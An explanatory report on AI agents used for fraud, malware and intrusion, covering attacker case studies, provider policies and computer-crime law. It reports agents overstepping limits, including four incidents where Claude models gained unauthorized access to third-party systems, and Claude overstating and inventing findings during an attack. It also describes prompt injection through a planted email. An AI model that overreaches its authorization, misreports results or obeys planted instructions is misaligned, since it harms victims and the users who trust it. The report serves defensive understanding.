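# How AI providers restrict the use of agents for fraud, malware and unauthorized access

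## What is agentic cyber misuse?

Agentic cyber misuse is the use of an AI agent to commit fraud, make or spread malicious software, or get into computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a terminal (a text window for running commands). People usually use the strongest models through a provider, a company that runs the model as a service. Because every request passes through its computers, the provider can set rules, watch for violations and cut off customers who break them.

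Providers have difficulty distinguishing authorized security testing from crime. A tester hired to break into a bank's network and find its weak points takes largely the same steps as a thief, and an agent working for either usually cannot check whether the bank gave permission.

### How an agent works

Hannah Moran of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), the model makes a plan, takes an action, reads the result, adjusts the plan and repeats the loop until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person.

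Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes the photo of each receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent reads the rejection and, without a script for this case, might ask whether it should look up the expense policy on the shared drive before trying again.

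Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model runs under, such as a rule never to submit a claim without confirmation. Without tools, the model could read a receipt but couldn't file it. The environment is the product in which the agent runs, and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. This division matters for misuse because a user can often supply everything except the model. In its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic notes that anyone can now download ready-made harnesses for offensive work.

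A person who asks a chatbot how to break into a server still has to understand the answer, find the right software, run it, work out why it failed and come back with a better question. An agent can do most of that itself, including reading its own error messages. Security researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available, and Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Chatbots mainly add knowledge, but agents also do the labor that used to limit how many victims one person could attack at once.

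This shift happened quickly. In February, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, found that AI was most useful for preparing cyberattacks and was not yet executing whole attacks on its own, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). By September, Anthropic was reporting that in most of the cyber operations it described, AI had carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic picked those cases because they were notable, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do with agents than of how often they do it.

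Agents do give the provider one advantage, the chance to step in partway through a task. The result of each action goes back to the model, so the provider's systems handle a running record of commands and replies, whereas a chatbot's provider would have only a question and an answer.

### Fraud, malware and unauthorized access

Fraud is deception for gain. A common example is a text message about a missed parcel that links to a copy of the courier's website, where victims enter their card numbers. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which applies the company's general rules to agents, prohibits building websites that mimic legitimate ones, impersonating people without their consent and making fraudulent payments.

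Malware is software that damages, spies on or takes over a device against its owner's wishes. A free game that secretly records everything its player types is malware, and so is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An agent can write malware and install it on machines it has access to.

Unauthorized access means entering a system or account without permission from someone entitled to give it. It doesn't require technical skill. For example, someone might open a former partner's email with a password saved on a shared laptop. Anthropic lists a similar case for agents, in which an agent uses another person's stored credentials to access or change that person's account. An agent that can operate a browser would do this the same way it does a legitimate task.

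In practice, fraud, malware and unauthorized access overlap. For example, an agent might commit fraud by emailing a small firm's bookkeeper while posing as the firm's bank. The attachment installs malware that copies passwords. The agent then uses those passwords to sign in to the firm's account without authorization, and commits fraud again by paying an invoice for goods that never existed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses its products, includes both malware and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) in its section on compromising computers and again in its section on fraud.

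It is still useful to distinguish fraud, malware and unauthorized access, because some are easier to spot than others. A request to write ransomware looks harmful, while a request to pay a fraudulent invoice looks like ordinary office work, and only facts from outside the conversation could reveal the fraud.

### The vocabulary of security testing

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system's security. The glossary kept by NIST, the US standards agency, has more than a dozen definitions under *vulnerability*, and several cover procedures and internal controls as well as software. By those definitions, a help desk that resets passwords for any caller who sounds plausible has a vulnerability, even if its software has no flaws. An exploit is a working means of taking advantage of a vulnerability. According to *Vulnerability*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, a vulnerability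 does harm only if somebody is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. Defenders also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing.

A penetration test is an agreed attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes testers "using the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers", often against real systems and data. Other definitions in the entry add that testers typically work under specific constraints. A red team has a broader task. NIST's *red team* entry describes a group authorized to imitate a potential adversary against an organization's defenses, partly to find out what works for the defenders. (AI companies also use "red teaming" for a different activity, trying to make a model misbehave.) A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. They don't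 sign a contract for each test, so the program's published rules serve as their permission.

All of this work depends on authorization, which is permission to access or test a system from someone entitled to give it. Entitlement is the hard part, because an employee can invite a friend to probe the company's network without having the right to authorize it. Anthropic therefore asks in-house red teams applying to its *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens some safeguards for security professionals, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance.

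The scope of an authorization is the set of systems, actions and dates it covers. Professional testers record it in a document called the rules of engagement, which Salesforce's training course *Get to Know Penetration Testing* describes as detailed guidelines and constraints. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which governs reports of flaws in the company's own systems, is a public example of a written scope. It covers technical flaws such as misconfigured systems, but excludes phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into handing over passwords or other information), physical intrusion and the takeover of other people's accounts. Reporting a misconfigured server is therefore within scope, but phishing an employee to get into the same server is not.

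A capability or request is dual-use if it can help both defenders and attackers. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic separates activities with little or no legitimate defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, from dual-use activities, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools. Dual-use activities are harder to restrict. According to Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report warned that it can be difficult to restrict harmful uses without slowing defensive work, including work on agents that find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

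Suppose a user tells an agent to find out whether a visitor can get past the login page of a clinic's patient portal. This is routine work if the clinic hired the user to test systems that include the portal, but otherwise it is an intrusion. The commands and the login page's responses can be identical in both cases. The difference is the agreement between the clinic and the user, which the agent may never have seen and the user can easily lie about.

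### Misuse, overreach and hijacking

When an agent ends up somewhere it shouldn't be, there are three quite different ways it could have got there.

In the simplest case of misuse, a user directs the agent to do harm. Most of a provider's rules and safeguards against fraud, malware and intrusion are meant to prevent this. The user isn't always the customer who pays for the account. Anthropic describes an attacker who stole a victim's API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks.

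An agent can also exceed its instructions when its user means no harm. It might misread what the user wanted, or treat a barrier as something to get around to finish the task. The harm can look much the same to the victim, since the agent is acting without authorization in either case. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems.

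Finally, an outsider can hijack someone else's agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. In Anthropic's example, an email contains an instruction to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might obey it while searching the inbox.

The distinction matters because banning the user makes sense against a fraudster, but does little about an agent that overreaches for an honest customer and punishes a user whose agent was hijacked. Responsibility is harder to divide, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires users to ensure that the agents they build or deploy follow its rules, including when those agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems.

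### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can act at several points, starting with the rules it sets before anyone types a request. Anthropic added a section on compromising computers and networks in its *Usage policy update* (2025), citing rapid advances in what agents could do. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in effect since November 12, added new examples because Claude had taken on longer and more independent work. Rules don't stop people who are willing to lie, but they define what counts as a violation and give the provider grounds to act on one.

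The next safeguard is the model's training. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes training Claude to recognize and decline requests for malicious code or fraudulent content. Users try to get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Training is also the only technical safeguard on this list that comes with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's service.

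Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that monitor requests, outputs or the model's internal signals while it runs and flag or block what they classify as harmful. Anthropic can respond to a flag by adding instructions that steer Claude's answer or by stopping the answer. Classifiers can also block legitimate requests. These false positives are especially likely to affect security professionals because their ordinary work resembles an attack.

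Verified access is meant to reduce that problem. A provider loosens some safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. Applicants to the *Cyber Verification Program* show government identification or a business registration and describe their security work. This check can establish who someone is and what they do for a living, but not whether the clinic agreed to today's test.

Limits on actions restrict what an agent can access, however the model has assessed the request. Anthropic lets users mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. These settings restrain an overreaching agent, but a malicious user will approve everything, so the provider has to set the limits against misuse. For example, before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in testing that spammers could benefit from it, and built in the option to disable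 the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

The remaining option is to enforce the rules after misuse has occurred. Some abuse is visible only in aggregate, so Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for patterns across an account. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit access, or suspend or close the account. The harm may already have happened by then, but closing the account still prevents the attacker's next job unless they can easily switch to another account or model.

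## What have attackers done with AI agents?

Most public evidence of how attackers use agents comes from the companies that provide the models. A provider can see the commands an agent ran and the instructions it was given, which a victim usually can't. But the provider decides which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check its account independently.

### Data extortion with a coding agent

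Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and then demand money not to publish it. Anthropic says the campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The criminal used the agent at every stage of the attack. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, copied records and sorted them by what they might be worth. It also read the victims' financial data to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal relied entirely on the threat of exposing the data, and did not lock victims' files as a ransomware gang would.

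Anthropic didn't say what percentage of the work the agent did. It said that Claude Code made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take, but later added that people had remained "very much in the loop" in this campaign. The attackers stole data including medical records, bank details and government credentials, but Anthropic didn't say how many victims paid. It published little about the agent's mistakes, noting only that the agent's first attempts to hide malicious tools from security software failed and that it then suggested other methods. The ransom notes and instructions in the report are simulated, so outside readers have only Anthropic's description to go on.

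In other cases in the same report, Claude supplied knowledge and code, and people carried out the attacks. A seller in the UK offered ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have written the encryption without Claude. A Chinese group spent nine months attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems, using Claude for advice and code.

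### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The next campaign went much further. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. (Some press coverage turned the 30 targets into 30 breaches.)

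The group had built software that split each attack into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote up what it had found. A person then had to approve the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems and made the final decision about which data to take.

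Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second, too fast for a person to type. The report includes two examples of how the work was divided. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on it.

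The percentage covers only the work of running the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

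Security practitioners were divided about the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained on LinkedIn that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that other organizations can search for in their own records. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those partners but doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account.

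Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as fast.

CyberScoop quoted Beaumont and Easterly from their public LinkedIn posts. Easterly also asked how often people had to step in and how reliable the agent's output was. Anthropic gave examples that partly answer the first question, but it published no logs that would settle the rest.

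Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose provider was likely to catch the group, and suggested that it wanted the attention. Her explanation is speculative, but it is a reason not to treat the campaign as typical of state espionage.

### The cases from 2026

Anthropic's next major set of cases, published in September 2026, covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists the main intrusions.

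| Attackers | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least eight organizations; more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | More than a terabyte from one technology provider; data belonging to about 200 customers of another company |
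| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Student data from an education company; citizen records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; an AI vendor's API keys |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organizations, including European political parties and media | Internal access to at least 14; about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

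The attackers did everything in the table with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Anthropic's top two classes, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and pointed to the safeguards on Mythos. This is encouraging, but it covers only the activity Anthropic detected.

Speed is the easiest to see of Anthropic's three signs of uplift. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another used agents to do nearly all of the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours.

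For scale, a single operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The extortionist who turned to AI companies found one approach that worked and repeated it against about thirty of them in four days, with small changes for each. (The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed.)

Attackers have used agents to get more out of each victim. The Russian group spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a stolen drone vision system, and recovered its design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The same group had agents monitor whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild it when they were, work that used to take attackers time after every detection.

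These figures measure the speed and scale of the operations, not how much AI helped, because nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without it. A conventional program can also search a million apps. Klein's estimate of a ten-person team for the 2025 campaign comes closest to a comparison, but it is one expert's judgment.

The Russian case has some outside support. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had already published a report in July 2026 on CaptiveCrunch, its name for one of the group's methods, which used compromised hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests. Microsoft's account makes it more likely that the attacks happened as described, but the method alone isn't enough to determine how much of the work AI did.

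CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* took the cases to mean that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. The best evidence for this is the hacktivist, one person who broke into at least 14 organizations and built a searchable website to expose members of a political movement by name. The undergraduates are weaker evidence because they weren't novices. They were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

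Anthropic also cautioned that more autonomous operations are not necessarily more harmful. Some operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, but a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Case studies can't show what most attackers do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

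The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for this kind of activity. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, which probably favors accounts that were active longer or stated their purpose more openly.

The best-known figure in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is 67%, the share of accounts in the study (560 of 832) that used AI for preparation such as writing malware. Because it is a share of accounts, it doesn't show how many attacks involved AI-written malware, or whether the malware worked or was ever used.

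Far fewer accounts used AI in the later stages of an attack. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques an attacker used was a much poorer guide to risk. The espionage group from 2025 used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but the group received the maximum score of 100 because its framework let the agent link the stages of an attack together.

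The proportion of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. The score counts potential as well as observed impact, so it can rise even if damage doesn't. Attackers' techniques also changed. Use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

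The study cannot establish the rate of misuse because it lacks the total number of accounts and the number of attackers who went undetected. The proportions within the sample also depend on which kinds of misuse Anthropic detects best. If 1,000 accounts wrote malware and another 1,000 moved through compromised networks, and the safeguards caught half of the first group and a tenth of the second, malware writing would appear five times as common among the banned accounts, although the two are equally common.

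For the same reason, the study's data can't support its claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The study measured a change in the mix of accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

### Have agents given attackers anything new?

OpenAI found in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from its models.

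OpenAI's case study *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals, that used ChatGPT to develop programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused openly malicious requests but supplied pieces of code that also have innocent uses, which the criminals probably assembled elsewhere. A companion case study, also titled *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes Korean-language accounts that worked on malware and drafted phishing emails. In both cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had provided abilities beyond what was already publicly available.

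We can infer little from that finding about an agent that breaks into a network itself, because in the Russian-speaking case OpenAI's models wrote and corrected code but didn't run any of the attackers' tools. Anthropic reported a break-in by an agent a month later.

In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* found that attackers still most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, much as other people do. But it also described a suspected Chinese group that had used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents switched between tools on their own and checked the vulnerabilities they found.

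The same report described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which was written like a textbook and included an invented severity score. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found it first and told the maker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably also interfered with its use.

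By November, Google was describing an attack that ran without human intervention. According to the subtitle of the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), agentic activity has crossed "a significant threshold". Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers had used a system called exploit_agent. Such tools succeed on their own but trade stealth for speed, leaving many traces for investigators. A year earlier, Anthropic had also claimed a "first", for a campaign in which people approved each major step. The two claims are compatible if "fully automated" means without those approvals.

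OpenAI's finding mostly still holds if "new" means a new kind of attack. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems. But agents have begun to help find new flaws of familiar kinds. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group's agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

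The finding no longer holds if a new ability means something that a particular attacker couldn't do before. A lone hacktivist with access to 14 organizations has gained a new ability, even if other people already knew every technique involved. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* is less reassuring than the company's 2025 reports. It warns that attackers are using AI to speed up malware development and enlarge their operations, and that they don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

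### Which stages still need skilled people

Agents have made the early, repetitive stages of an attack much easier. They can map a target's systems with almost no guidance, and the Chinese-speaking group had them do this while its members were away. They also write and adapt malware, as they did for hundreds of the banned accounts, and try stolen passwords on many systems. Agents also make it easier to sort stolen data, which used to require people who could read through thousands of files. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude worked most independently at this stage.

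Agents moved through compromised networks in the most serious campaigns, but few of the banned accounts used AI that way. This is harder because every network is different and the agent has to react to what it finds. The rise in account discovery suggests that more attackers are now trying it.

Expertise still helps in finding unknown vulnerabilities. An agent can produce candidate vulnerabilities around the clock, but someone has to know which products are worth examining and whether a result is real. The Chinese-speaking group tested its findings in its own lab, and the criminals in Google's case may have ruined a working exploit through their errors.

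It isn't clear how much skill an attacker needs to stay hidden. The Russian espionage group automated part of that work, the rebuilding of its malware, whereas the fully automated tools Google described were easy to detect. The difference may be due to the people who designed the systems, since the Russian group's operators kept refining their agents' instructions.

In 2025, the operators had to verify everything Claude reported because it invented some findings, and this took skill. Attackers have since begun to automate this checking too. The extortionist's system retested each finding before adding it to a report, and the hacktivist had agents check findings from different AI models.

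People still choose the targets and decide how to profit from what they steal. Those decisions are important but take little technical skill, and the 2025 extortionist let Claude suggest the ransom. Building the framework for the espionage campaign did take skill, and Klein called it the hardest part of the campaign. Less than a year later, several of the groups in Anthropic's report were using frameworks that anyone can download.

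## What do providers' rules and the law forbid?

Almost every operation in the previous section broke both the provider's rules and the criminal law, because nobody had given the attackers permission. Permission is harder to judge in ordinary work, such as when a researcher tests a stranger's website with good intentions or a customer sends an agent to a shop that doesn't want it. Providers, legislators and courts disagree about whose permission counts in these cases and what it covers.

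### Anthropic's rules on computer systems

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eight kinds of prohibited activity under the heading of compromising computers and networks without authorization. Six are prohibited only when done without permission, and the other two are prohibited regardless of permission.

| Prohibited activity | Condition in the clause | What permission would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities | Without the system owner's authorization | Testing a client's patient portal |
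| Gaining access or extra privileges, by technical attack or social engineering | "Unauthorized" | Phoning a client's help desk to see whether it gives out passwords |
| Creating or installing tools that intercept communications or monitor devices | Without the system owner's authorization | Monitoring a company's own laptops |
| Developing lasting, hidden remote-access tools, such as altered firmware | "Unauthorized" | Testing whether a client would notice one |
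| Creating automated tools that compromise many systems | Without authorization | Checking whether one flaw opens all of a client's servers |
| Bypassing logins, security software or monitoring | Without authorization | Trying to get past a client's login page |
| Creating or distributing malware | None | Not mentioned in the clause |
| Denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), and tools for them or for running networks of hijacked computers | None | Not mentioned in the clause |

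An exception at the end of the list allows security research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns or operates, on systems whose owner has authorized the work, or within the scope of a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure policy (an organization's published rules for reporting flaws). The work must also comply with the law.

The exception applies to the whole list, so it seems to cover the last two clauses too. A shop could flood its own website with traffic before a big sale to see whether the site holds up. Malware is less clear, because Anthropic bans it again in the policy's section on fraud, which has no exception for security work. If a red team wanted imitation ransomware for an agreed exercise, one section would permit it and another would prohibit it. An analyst taking apart a virus someone else wrote has an easier case, since the computer clause covers only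 creating and distributing malware.

The owner's permission isn't always enough. A man who owns the phone his wife carries can authorize monitoring software on it under the computer clause, but the policy's section on surveillance prohibits tracking people without their own consent. An electricity company also has to be careful how it tests whether an attack could cut the power, because the policy separately bans disrupting critical infrastructure, and that ban has no exception for authorized tests.

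The computer section took effect on September 15, 2025, around the time Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. In the announcement, Anthropic said it would continue to support work such as finding vulnerabilities with the owner's consent.

Anthropic's help page for agents doesn't quite match its main policy. The help page prohibits using agents to run commands that attempt privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a system than an account is supposed to have. This is a normal part of a penetration test, and the main policy allows it with permission, but the help page doesn't mention permission in that clause. On malware, the help page is less strict than the main policy. It prohibits installing malware without authorization, while the main policy prohibits creating it at all. Anthropic has said that the help page only illustrates the main policy and doesn't override it,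 so a tester with a contract should be safe, though one who reads only the help page could easily conclude otherwise.

### How other companies word the ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, address the same conduct in one clause, which prohibits destroying, compromising or breaching "another's system or property" and gives abusive cyber activity as an example. Because of the word "another's", the clause doesn't prohibit users from attacking their own systems. The policies don't list forbidden tools or include a written exception for hired testers, who have to trust that OpenAI won't treat their work as a violation.

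OpenAI has a fuller definition in its Cyber Abuse Policy, which customers must accept to join Daybreak, its program for security professionals. The policy defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, which means tampering with data, exposing it or making the system unusable. Dual-use work counts as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorization or goes beyond what they are authorized to do.

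A tester hired to test a clinic's patient portal commits abuse by moving on to its payroll system if the contract doesn't authorize that. It is also abuse if the tester stays inside the portal but plans to sell the patient records, because the intent is abusive even though every action is within scope. Anthropic's computer section has no test of intent, but its sections on fraud and privacy would probably cover the planned sale.

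Anthropic and OpenAI also treat tools differently. Anthropic prohibits developing a tool for denial-of-service attacks even if no one uses it, unless the exception for security work applies. Under OpenAI's definition, a reviewer would have to judge whether writing the tool helped to compromise a system, which gives users less warning than Anthropic's rule does.

OpenAI also published guidance for its browsing agent, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025). It lists phishing, fake storefronts and attempts to bypass the limits on OpenAI's own services, but it has no clause on breaking into other people's systems, so users have to consult the general policies for that.

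Anthropic and OpenAI don't apply the same rules to every customer. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. The public rules therefore don't show everything that a government agency may do with these models.

The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibits content that facilitates spam, phishing, malware or the disruption of other people's services. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. These exceptions are broader than Anthropic's but much vaguer. A tester can check whether they have a client's permission, but can't be sure how Google would weigh the public benefit.

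Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from 2025, prohibits creating malware and doing anything that could impair the working of a website or computer system. The clause doesn't mention the owner's permission, so on a literal reading it forbids even stress-testing your own website. This matters less in practice because people can run Llama on their own computers, where Meta can't see what they do with it and has no account to close, though it can end their license.

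### What authorization means in law

Anthropic's exception covers only lawful work, so users also need to know what the law counts as authorization. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The offenses it defines include obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Victims who suffer certain kinds of loss can also sue under it.

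Congress never defined "without authorization", but the phrase mainly covers outsiders, such as a thief who signs in with a stolen password. "Exceeds authorized access" covers people who have permission to use a computer but obtain information there that they aren't entitled to.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, people exceed their access if they get into files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them, but not if they look at permitted information for an improper purpose.

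For example, a nurse whose login opens every patient's record doesn't violate the CFAA by looking up her ex-husband out of curiosity, though she may well break privacy law and lose her job. She probably would violate it by finding a way into personnel files that the hospital has locked to her.

The Court described access as a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract or written policy can too. Agents have made this question more important, because many websites let in anyone with an account and rely on their terms of service to keep automated visitors out.

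Providers' rules can be stricter than the CFAA. If a police officer had an agent run Van Buren's search today, the AI provider could close his account for violating someone's privacy, even though the search wouldn't violate the CFAA.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research done without permission. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system and its users safer. It doesn't cover people who look for flaws in order to extort the owner, even if they call it research.

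The federal prosecution policy doesn't require the system owner's consent, but Anthropic's exception does, unless the researcher owns or operates the system or is working within a published disclosure program. Someone who uses Claude to probe a stranger's website and reports what they find might therefore be safe from federal charges but still break Anthropic's rules. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so the website's owner can still sue and a state can still bring charges under its own statute. A later administration can also withdraw the policy.

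Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access that you know is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if you aren't entitled to control that access and don't have consent from someone who is. As Parliament passed it, the Act has no defense for good-faith research, so someone who tests a website without consent can commit this offense even if they mean well. A later amendment made it an offense to make or supply a tool intending it to be used for such a crime. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating a statutory defense for researchers who find and report flaws.

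### When the user agrees and the website refuses

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the best test so far of whose permission counts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can find and buy things for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of what the browser is showing to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next. The browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon.

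Before Perplexity released its AI browser, Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products weren't welcome in Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (a label that browsers send to websites) that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

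Amazon initially won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In that case, Facebook users had let a company called Power into their accounts, and Power kept accessing them after Facebook ordered it to stop.

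The appeals court in *Power Ventures* gave the example of a man whose friend gives him the key to her safe deposit box and permission to open it. If he brings a shotgun and the bank throws him out, his friend's permission doesn't entitle him to go back in. By the same reasoning, Amazon's refusal would override a customer's permission.

The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction against Perplexity during the appeal and vacated it on August 4, but didn't decide whose permission counts. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that this means a person. In its view, the assistant, however advanced, is a tool, and the user was the one who accessed Amazon. Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's, so Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon and didn't need authorization.

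The judges also worried that millions of customers could be criminals if, as Amazon argued, sending an assistant to a shop that doesn't want it is hacking. Courts are supposed to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, and the Ninth Circuit did so here.

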